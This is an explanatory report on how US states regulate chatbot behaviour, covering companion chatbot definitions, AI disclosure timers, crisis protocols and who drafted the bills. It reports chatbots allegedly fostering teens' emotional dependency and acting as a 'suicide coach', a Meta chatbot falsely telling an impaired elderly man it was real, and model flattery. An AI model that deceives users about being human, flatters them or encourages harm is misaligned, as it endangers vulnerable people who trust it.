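# How US States Regulate the Behaviour of AI Systems

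## Why are state legislatures writing rules for AI behaviour?

The United States has no general federal statute on artificial intelligence, and most of the binding law on how AI systems may behave towards their users comes from the states. State laws now require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, to respond in set ways when a user mentions suicide, to treat children differently from adults and not to take on certain professional roles. The term "AI behaviour rule" means a duty about what an AI system says or does to users, as distinct from rules on data, hiring decisions or copyright. A few states also impose safety duties on the companies that train the most capable models.

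Most of the behaviour rules concern companion chatbots. Under most state definitions, these are conversational AI systems that act like a person and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A well-known example is Character.AI, an app on which users talk with chatbots based on real or fictional characters. Some people also treat general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as companions. A July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that over half used them regularly (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

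### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a lawsuit that October (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reported.

*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana Peralta of Colorado started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. According to *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (Intelligibberish, 2026), she died in November 2023, before Setzer, but her family did not sue until September 2025, so legislators heard about Setzer's death long before hers.

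The third case involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant made by OpenAI. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". Nolan reported that OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for Raine's death.

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The families' claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. Google was a defendant because the founders had worked there before starting Character.AI, and the families' lawyers argued that they had developed the underlying technology there. In 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. According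 to Nolan, the filings contained a "settlement in principle" and no admission of liability, and the parties did not disclose the terms. The Florida court, which had earlier let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case.

So no trial in these five cases tested whether a chatbot caused a death. Legislators who cite the cases rely on the families' allegations, published chat records and their own judgement that the danger is plausible. That may well be enough, since a legislature does not need proof of causation to act, but it does not show how much harm any given rule would have prevented.

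The cases shaped the bills. In October 2025 MLex described bereaved parents suing in several states and telling their stories to lawmakers across the country. State Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored both of California's companion chatbot laws, said Raine's death hit especially close to home, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, compared the 2026 bills with the 13 lawsuits filed by March. Both object to designs that foster emotional dependency and to missing safety features such as age checks and parental controls.

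Lawsuits also led at least one company to change its product before most of the statutes existed. In October 2025, Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters.

### How a state makes and enforces a rule

A state law begins when a legislator introduces a bill. A committee reviews it, and then each chamber votes on it. Every state has two chambers except Nebraska, which has one. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must approve the changes, according to the Washington State Legislature's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*, and a joint committee can try to settle any disagreement. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it or, in California and many other states, lets it become law without a signature. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, and a new law there normally takes effect on 1 January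 of the following year, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Such delays are common, which is why many of the chatbot laws of 2026 have not yet taken effect.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, usually handle enforcement. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* calls them the primary enforcers of consumer law in their states. They can act without a chatbot statute. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Kentucky's attorney general became the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, in January 2026. On 14 October 2026, eight more attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI that shared long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits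 Piling Up at OpenAI*). Those suits rest on general consumer protection law. A chatbot statute adds specific duties that a company can read in advance, and sometimes a private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves.

Legislators wanted rules because of the deaths, but the states are the ones writing them for political reasons. Congress has stalled. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that after governors vetoed or derailed broader state bills, lawmakers came back with narrower ones. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened action against state AI laws, but the White House said it would not target laws that protect children. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) says that exception cleared the way for both Republican and Democratic states to legislate. As of March,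 Democrats had introduced 53% of the year's chatbot bills and Republicans 46%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### From bot disclosure to the 2026 wave

The oldest behaviour rules deal with deception in commerce and politics, not companionship. California's SB 1001, in force since 2019, makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Taft's *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026) also lists a similar New Jersey statute.

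In 2025, five states enacted laws specific to chatbots: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. Illinois and Nevada restricted the use of AI in therapy without defining chatbots. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and requires companies to disclose regularly that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, imposes similar duties for all users and a few extra ones for users whom the company knows to be minors.

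Chatbot laws then spread quickly. In mid-April 2026, Nebraska became the fourth state that year to enact one (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026). By June, 11 states had such laws, including the earlier ones in California and New York, and a Hawaii bill was awaiting the governor's signature (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). On 1 September, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed twelve. Three were already in force, in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

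Other published totals are higher, mostly because they count different things. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states in August. It includes any statute that explicitly covers chatbots, which adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, and it lists two laws for New York. The November version of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills in 37 states, up from 98 bills in 34 states in March. That count measures legislative interest, since it covers every chatbot bill lawmakers introduced during the year and most bills never become law.

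The count of twelve states also misses new laws in states that already had one. On 10 September California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's provisions on minors with much more detailed ones. On 28 October New York's governor signed a ban on a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) lists among them flattery, encouragement of secrecy and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions. Both laws regulate chatbots' conduct more extensively than the laws of 2025 did.

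### The layers of a chatbot product

A chatbot has several layers, and a legal duty may apply to any of them. The first is the trained model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *Protecting well being of users* that it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. The second is the system instructions, a text the model receives before each conversation. The third is filters, such as the classifier (a small separate AI model) that Anthropic uses to scan Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. The last is the interface the user sees, where a banner with helplines appears when the classifier flags a conversation.

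Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* explains that the helpline banner does not come from Claude itself. A company can therefore show a suicidal user a phone number whatever the model writes, even if the reply underneath is harmful.

Different companies may control different layers. The developer trains the model, while the operator offers the chatbot to the public and may be renting someone else's model. Eichen and Leong point out that the companion laws put the duty on the operator, whichever model it uses. An operator with a rented model can rewrite the instructions, add a filter or redesign the screen, but it has much less control over how the model is trained.

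The enacted rules fall into five families, and each bears on different layers.

| Family | Typical duty | Example | Layers it mainly acts on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Tell users they are talking to an AI | New York's 2025 companion law | Interface; also the model where a law forbids it to claim to be human |
| Crisis response | Detect suicidal statements and refer the user to help | All twelve companion laws | Filters and interface |
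| Protection of minors | Block sexual content and manipulative engagement | California's Adam's Law | Account set-up, filters, model |
| Professional roles | Do not pose as a licensed professional | Tennessee's SB 1580, on mental health | System instructions and model |
| Frontier safety | Publish and follow a plan against catastrophic risk | California's SB 53 | Model, and the developer's own procedures |

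The first four families overlap heavily, and one statute often contains all of them. Tobey and colleagues found at least eight state laws on mental-health chatbots. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois arose instead from concern about events such as biological weapons attacks or large-scale hacks, and they place duties on developers.

### Four questions to ask of a rule

A legislature can order something that no company is able to do. A rule is technically coherent if companies can carry it out, which depends on the answers to three questions.

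Some rules depend on facts that the party they bind may not be able to observe. SB 243's original duties towards minors applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor, and an operator that never asked might never know. Adam's Law requires operators to determine every user's age or else protect everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Some triggers are hard to observe because their wording is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's new categories raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

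Companies can control some AI behaviours more reliably than others. Ordinary software can display a notice every three hours without fail, but there is no equally reliable way to prevent flattery, which is a tendency of the trained model. When Anthropic gave three of its late-2025 models older conversations in which Claude may have been flattering the user, and asked them to continue, they corrected course appropriately in 10%, 16.5% and 37% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, and the same models did far better than their predecessor in simulated conversations. Anthropic thinks the low scores reflect a trade-off between warmth and flattery, so a company that trains away flattery may also lose some warmth.

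Measured compliance depends a good deal on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations on the same subject. Anthropic ran both tests without the system instructions, so the scores describe only the model, not the whole product that people use. A regulator who asks for a compliance rate would also need to specify the test.

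The fourth question is whether the rule reduces harm, which is separate from whether it is technically coherent. An operator can easily trigger, display and log a reminder that the chatbot is not human, but the reminder may make no difference to a lonely teenager. Rhode Island will require operators to report each year how often their crisis protocols were activated. A rising figure could mean more users in distress, a more sensitive filter or more users overall, and it would not show whether users in distress got help.

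## Which chatbots do the laws cover, and who shaped the definitions?

These duties apply only to products that fit a statute's definition of a chatbot. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, sort the twelve companion laws into two groups. Most cover only bots that act like a person and sustain a relationship across several interactions. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any bot that simulates human conversation through text, audio or video. This division is useful but rough. For a product such as ChatGPT, it matters more whether a definition depends on what a system can do or on what its maker designed it to do.

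### The definitions side by side

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by its abilities, regardless of its maker's purpose. The term covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", "including by" showing human-like traits and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Most summaries treat the ability to sustain a relationship as a requirement, but the word "including" leaves room to argue that it is only an example, in which case a bot with no memory could also qualify.

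Hawaii's definition centres on the system's purpose. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in force since July, covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship", but only if it does so in all three of these ways: remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asking questions about emotions that go beyond a reply to the user, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The act also defines a user as someone who has or creates an account or profile. Read literally, this definition excludes a person who chats without signing up, so the duty to respond to "user prompts" about suicide would not protect that person.

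Colorado's law covers any AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound, according to the official summary of the enacted law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The definition does not require a relationship with the user or a memory. In August the state's attorney general proposed rules that would explain some of these terms. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would treat a service as open to the public whether it is free or paid and whether or not people have to sign up, but would not include a tool that a company restricts to its own staff.

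Published readings of Connecticut's law conflict over how broad its definition is. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a two-part definition, under which the model communicates in natural language and "simulates human conversation and interaction through text, audio or video". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* calls the definition more targeted than those of Nebraska and Idaho, and says it focuses on systems that can sustain a relationship over time. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing because it quotes the wording. Tobey and colleagues also call the law broad, but they work at the same firm, so their opinion is not independent.

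| State | What the system must do | What the test turns on | Exempt products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Give human-like replies and be able to meet social needs | Capability | Business and customer-service bots, limited video-game bots, simple voice speakers |
| Hawaii | Remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and discuss personal matters | Design | None |
| Colorado | Simulate human conversation, as its main function, for the public | Main function | Eleven kinds in the House text of April 2026 |
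| Connecticut (as DLA Piper quotes it) | Communicate in natural language and simulate human conversation | Function | A detailed list, including some narrow tools |

### The exemptions

Tobey and colleagues found that every companion law except Hawaii's exempts business bots or bots with other narrow functions. California has three exemptions. The first covers bots "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The second covers video-game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third covers stand-alone voice speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions. An earlier draft exempted only customer-service bots, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governing reported that the bill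 narrowed considerably during drafting and lost some of its support.

Colorado's list of exemptions also grew. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) had six exemptions when its sponsors introduced it in February. By 20 April, the House version had eleven, with new ones for shopping assistants, theme-park characters, certain health-care businesses and narrow educational tools. The Senate amended the bill again before it passed.

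Legislators also made some exemptions harder to get. The February text exempted any bot designed for a narrow topic. The April text exempted such a bot only if it also could not produce sexually explicit output or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. California's video-game exemption has a similar condition.

Companies may not be able to meet this condition. Many narrow bots run on a general language model, which can discuss suicide or sex unless instructions and filters stop it, and determined users sometimes get around both. Hardly any such bot qualifies if "cannot" means never, under any prompting, but many do if it means that the bot normally refuses. The condition could also have a perverse effect. A homework bot that answers a suicidal child with a helpline number and a few kind sentences is arguably maintaining a dialogue about self-harm, so it might lose its exemption.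 A bot that changes the subject would keep it.

Hawaii does not need exemptions because its definition is so narrow. For example, the definition excludes an airline's booking bot because the bot does not ask passengers, unprompted, how they have been feeling.

### Four products put to the test

A romance app meets California's definition because it offers affection, remembers the user and plays a character. It also meets Colorado's, because its main function is plainly to simulate human conversation. But it could fall outside Hawaii's definition. An app whose character is affectionate but never asks unprompted emotional questions would fail one of its three conditions, and an operator could presumably instruct the model not to ask them.

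A general-purpose assistant with memory is much harder to classify. In California, the operator's best argument is the exemption for productivity tools, but that exemption requires that people use the bot "only" for the listed purposes, and some users of ChatGPT and Claude talk to them about their lives. Memory strengthens the case for coverage, since the assistant can resume a personal conversation where it stopped. So the assistant is probably covered, but SB 243 does not define the phrase "social needs", and its meaning remains unclear. Almost any fluent model can comfort a lonely person if asked. If that is enough, the definition covers nearly every modern chatbot, and only the exemptions narrow the law's scope.

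Under Colorado's definition, the argument would be about the word "primarily". An operator could say that its assistant mainly writes code, drafts letters and answers questions, and that conversation is just how people give it instructions. The state could answer that everything the assistant does for an ordinary user takes the form of a simulated human conversation. The state has the better argument, and the April exemptions do not help the operator because they cover tools designed and marketed for businesses, not consumer assistants.

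Hawaii's definition probably excludes the same assistant, because its maker designed it for tasks, not companionship. But if training has produced an assistant that remembers its users and asks about their feelings, a court would have to decide whether the company "designed" it to do so.

A shop's help bot should be exempt in every state, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that SB 243 might cover website chatbots with innocuous purposes. The difficulty is again the word "only", since the bill exempts bots used only for customer service. If a customer tracking a parcel starts to talk about a divorce, and the bot, which runs on a general model, responds warmly, customer service is no longer its only use. Colorado's April text has a broader definition but gives the shop a clearer exemption, because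 it exempts a bot "primarily designed" for commerce, however a particular customer uses it.

The last product is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Colorado's law doesn't cover a hobbyist who runs a companion on a home computer for personal use only, because the public has no access. California's SB 243 would cover the hobbyist only if people can make a platform available to themselves, which seems a strained reading. If the hobbyist puts the companion on a public website, both laws probably apply. SB 243 has no minimum number of users and no exception for non-commercial projects, so the hobbyist would have to maintain the same crisis protocol and file the same annual report as a large company.

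### Who is the operator?

Often one company trains the model and another builds and sells the app. California's SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this covers any business that offers a chatbot, not just those that develop one. The app company is therefore an operator. A developer that supplies only the model probably is not, but SB 243 does not address that question. It also does not mention app stores, which Hawaii's act expressly excludes if they only provide access.

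Hawaii's act explicitly shields a company that makes a model from liability when a third party uses the model in a companion that breaks the rules. But the act defines an operator as a person who "develops and makes available" a companion to the public. If one firm builds a complete companion and another sells it under its own brand, each could argue that it is not the operator, because the builder did not offer the companion to the public and the seller did not develop it.

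Colorado's bill began with much the same wording and a similar shield for developers. The House removed the shield by April, and the enacted definition also includes anyone who offers a conversational service to a consumer, which closes the gap for resellers. Under the draft rules, making a service publicly available includes offering it "to a third party through sale, licensing, or other means", so a developer that licenses a finished chatbot to other businesses could also be an operator. The draft definitions leave unclear whether a model without an app is a "service", and therefore whether the same applies to a developer that licenses only the model.

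### Who wrote the bills?

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six followed the structure of a law that Oregon had just passed, with changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded popular products from Meta and Google. The bills also limited who could sue, and their wording might have let a company avoid its duties towards minors when a child had not registered an account.

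Google voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that tech lobbyists supply full bill texts and then use proxy groups to make the support look local. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill and said that Google works with lawmakers provision by provision.

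The headline of McQue's report, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, makes the stronger claim that Google is writing the laws. The shared wording Transformer found is good evidence of a common source but weaker evidence of who wrote that source, because legislators also copy from one another.

Five of the six bills became law in some form. Transformer had expected Nebraska's to die in committee, but legislators folded it into another bill that passed, according to *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The industry did not get everything it wanted. Colorado's House deleted the exemption for chatbots inside other apps. The Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) records that negotiators from the two chambers replaced "conversational artificial intelligence services" with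 "AI companion" throughout the bill. That change may have helped Google more than the lost exemption would have, since a general assistant, wherever it appears, probably falls outside the new definition.

Arizona's HB 2311, sponsored by Representative Rivero, a Republican, passed both chambers but was vetoed by the governor, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would have required a reminder every three hours that the chatbot was not human. In the version Transformer examined, the duties towards minors applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a child without an account would have had no extra protection.

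Advocacy groups also write bills. Public Citizen offers legislators a model bill and help with passing it. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, treats chatbots as products whose makers are responsible for the harm they cause. More than 70 organizations endorse the bill, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*. Google is therefore not alone in supplying text to legislators, although a company that drafts the definition of its own product has a more direct interest in the result.

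Public Citizen's tracker gives a rough idea of who was winning by June. Of the 13 enacted bills it listed, it classed nine as protecting only against "extreme harms". It placed only two, from Washington and Georgia, in its categories for protecting minors from manipulative features, and Georgia's covered only some of those features. These classifications reflect what the group wants from a law.

### Narrow or broad?

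Critics argue that narrow definitions exempt the products most people use. This objection is strong against Hawaii's law, because its test of intended purpose could exclude general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, the product over which Adam Raine's family is suing. The objection is much weaker against California's law, whose definition sounds narrow but probably covers the large assistants.

Businesses worry that the laws will cover harmless tools, and the burden would depend on the size of the operator. A shop that fell under SB 243 would need a published crisis protocol, a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors and, from July 2027, an annual report to the state. A large retailer could manage that easily. A small one that rents its bot would depend on the supplier for most of it, and might prefer to switch the bot off. But this supports clear exemptions more than a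 narrow definition, because the shop's trouble in California comes from the word "only" in the exemption, which Colorado's drafters avoided.

Another weakness of a purpose test is that the company controls most of the evidence. It writes the marketing and the design documents, and it can call a product a productivity tool even while millions of people confide in it. A regulator can check a chatbot's capabilities independently by talking to it. Colorado's approach, a broad definition with exemptions for particular functions, therefore seems better, provided the state can keep the list of exemptions under control. Legislators nearly doubled that list in two months, and the Colorado Department of Law has already proposed rules to clarify what the exemptions mean.

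## What must a chatbot tell users about itself?

Nearly every chatbot statute requires the operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI. States differ on which users operators must tell and how often.

### When the notice is due

California's SB 243 takes the lightest approach towards adults. An operator must tell them that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was, and the statute sets no interval for repeating the notice. According to an early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill once required a notice to all users at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours. In the enacted law, the three-hour interval applies only to users the operator knows to be minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. The law requires this reminder "by default", which suggests that someone can switch it off,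 without specifying who. The reminder rule lasts until Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027.

It is unclear how an operator should apply the reasonable-person test. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to give the notice even if they think most people would realise they are talking to a machine, because injured users can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

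Whether people would be misled into thinking a chatbot is human depends on its persona and marketing as well as the model. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants chatted by text for five minutes with a human and an AI at once, then picked which one was the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions told it to adopt a human-like persona, but only 36% of the time without the persona. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion, however, starts out knowing that it is an AI.

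Maine applies a similar test to commerce. LD 1727, codified as the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), requires a clear notice when a chatbot "or any other computer technology" might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. It also sets no interval for repeating the notice.

New York dropped the test. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires that every user of an AI companion get a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026) describes the opening notice as due at the start of each interaction, but the statute requires it at most once a day.

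Washington and Georgia also cover all users, and both shorten the interval between reminders to an hour for minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* takes effect six months later. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) incorrectly lists Georgia among the states with three-hour reminders for everyone, including minors.

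Connecticut combines the two approaches. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires a notice only if a reasonable user would take the companion for a human, but lets the operator choose between a label that stays visible throughout and a series of timed notices. The act defines a companion as a system that is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", so FPF was right that the definition is targeted, and the broader wording that DLA Piper quoted does not determine which products these duties cover.

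| State | Which users must get a notice | Timing for adults | Timing for minors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 243) | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always | No interval | Every three hours, with a break reminder |
| New York | All companion users | Start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Same as adults |
| Washington | All companion users | Start, then every three hours | Start, then hourly |
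| Georgia | All companion users | Start of each session, then every three hours | Start of each session, then hourly |
| Connecticut | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled | Permanent label, or first use in 24 hours and then every three hours | Permanent label, or first use in 24 hours and then hourly |
| Hawaii | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always | No interval | Permanent label, or start of each session and then hourly with a break reminder |
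| Maine | Consumers who might be misled in a commercial dealing | No interval | Same as adults |
| Utah, commercial bots | Customers who clearly ask | When asked | Same as adults |

In a late change, the Hawaii Legislature's negotiators replaced a three-hour notice with the hourly rule and limited it to users who the operator knows or is reasonably certain are minors. An operator that chooses the permanent label instead does not have to suggest breaks.

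Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generally requires a business to disclose its use of AI in a consumer transaction only when someone makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. Members of licensed occupations must disclose it upfront in high-risk uses, such as personalised medical or financial advice. A business that discloses at the outset and throughout is safe from enforcement under these rules. Under Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI before the first use, at the next use after seven days away, and whenever the user asks.

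### Colorado's abandoned general rule

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have imposed a much wider duty, requiring businesses to tell consumers that they were interacting with AI in any kind of product, not just companions. It never took effect. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals and rewrites the part of the state code that held the old law, so that it now covers automated technology in "consequential decisions", such as those on loans, jobs and housing. The remaining disclosure duty, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, requires a business to tell people before it uses such technology to materially influence a decision about them.

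Colorado moved the duty to identify a chatbot to a separate act, HB 26-1263. Operators of conversational services must tell users that the service is AI at the first interaction of each day and whenever a user asks. They must also either repeat the disclosure every three hours or provide a permanent notice. But the act exempts shopping assistants and many business tools, which the general rule would have covered. Colorado shoppers who mistake a shop's bot for a member of staff will therefore not have the protection that was due to start in June 2026, although ordinary consumer law still forbids deception.

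From January 2027, California's AB 1609 will forbid businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human. They will also have to give a notice where customers are likely to be misled, and let customers ask for a human agent.

### Building the timer

It is hard to decide what time to count towards a timed notice. Suppose someone talks to a companion chatbot from 7 to 8 pm, stops for dinner, and returns from 9 to 10:30 pm. Three and a half hours have passed, but the person has chatted for only two and a half. Whether New York requires a reminder depends on whether dinner ended the interaction, and the law firm Davis Polk points out that the statute gives no way to tell. ZwillGen, another law firm, reads California's interval as three hours of continuous use, although the statute uses the word "continuing".

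Washington's wording is even odder. The interval for adults runs during "continued" interaction, while the interval for minors runs during "continuous" interaction. Read literally, a short break might restart the interval for a minor but not for an adult, which is very unlikely to be what the legislature intended.

Operators can avoid most of these problems by showing notices more often than the law may require, since the statutes set only a minimum frequency. The simplest design stores the time of the last notice with the user's account on the company's server. Before displaying each reply, the app checks whether the interval has passed, and if so it shows the notice and records the new time. Because this method counts all elapsed time, the notice never appears later than it would if the app counted only active use. It also works across devices, whereas a timer on the phone would start again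 when the user moved to a laptop. The server can't link the devices of people without accounts, but this matters little if the app shows a notice at the start of every new session.

A permanent label can replace timed notices in Connecticut and Colorado, and for minors in Hawaii. It is less certain to meet the requirements in New York, Washington or Georgia. An operator could argue that a label in constant view notifies the user continuously, and therefore at least every three hours. However, other states' laws list a label and timed notices as alternatives, which suggests that they are different things.

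Voice products can't display a written label. New York allows a spoken notice and Connecticut an "audible" one, so the app can play a recorded sentence between turns of the conversation. A recording is safer than instructing the model to give the notice every three hours, since the model may not track time reliably and may paraphrase the notice or leave it out.

A company that builds an app on another firm's model can do all of this without the supplier's help if it controls the app's interface. Some businesses rent a finished chatbot and place it on their website, and Orrick warns that they may have little control over its design. They would need the supplier to build the notices in or promise them in the contract. The supplier often has no duty of its own under state law. Connecticut excludes a company that provides a model or system to others and does not solely determine how it reaches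 users, and Georgia's act creates no liability for the developer of a service that a separate operator offers to the public.

### The ban on claiming to be human

A notice is of limited use if the chatbot then contradicts it. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been left cognitively impaired by a stroke. A Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died of his injuries. The conversation had opened with a notice that the messages were generated by AI, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

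Under Washington's law, operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks, and from producing any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. Connecticut has almost the same rule, and both states' rules protect users of every age.

Other states protect fewer people. Georgia's enacted law covers only users whom the operator knows, or should have known, to be minors, although an earlier draft, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540*, covered all users. Oregon's rule also applies only to known or suspected minors, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Both states' rules also cover claims to be sentient, so operators there have to control what their chatbots say about a question philosophers have not settled. Hawaii's rule covers users of any age, but only while they are seeking or receiving help in a suicide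 or self-harm crisis.

This duty is much harder to meet than the timer because it applies to the model's own words, including in role-play. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to play a ship's captain in 1800, and the captain mentions his childhood in Bristol. That is a human biography in the first person, and Washington's act has no exception for fiction, so a strict reading might require the operator to prevent the line. The better reading is that the chatbot has not claimed anything, since the user wrote the premise and knows a chatbot is speaking. The phrase "reasonable measures" allows that reading, but no court has had to decide the point because the act is not yet in force.

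Under the better reading, the chatbot may stay in character until the user sincerely wants to know. But the question "Are you a human?" can come from another character in the story or from a confused person who no longer treats it as a story. The model has to infer which from context, and much of that context may be misleading if a companion chatbot has played the user's husband for six months. A cautious operator would have the chatbot step out of the story whenever the question is ambiguous. This annoys some users, but it does far less harm than staying in character with someone who sincerely wants to know.

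The operator can enforce such a rule through the system instructions and a filter on replies, and a developer can train the model on examples of personas that answer the question truthfully. All of these measures sometimes fail, so the operator has to test them with blunt questions, pleading users, foreign languages, invented personas and, above all, long conversations. As described earlier, Claude scored lower in long test conversations about suicide than on single messages, which is a reason not to rely on one-line tests here either. The tests should also include fiction in which nobody is confused about whether they are talking to an AI, because a filter that blocks every human character would get a perfect safety score but ruin the product.

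An earlier draft of Washington's law, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required operators to "prohibit and prevent" such claims. No company could guarantee that a language model would never make them, and legislators seem to have recognised this. The enacted law instead requires reasonable measures, which a company can document and a regulator can examine.

### Do the notices change anything?

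People who assume they are talking to a human can behave very differently once they learn it is a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation. This is strong evidence for laws like Maine's, because it shows that the information matters to customers. It also shows how much a company can gain by hiding it.

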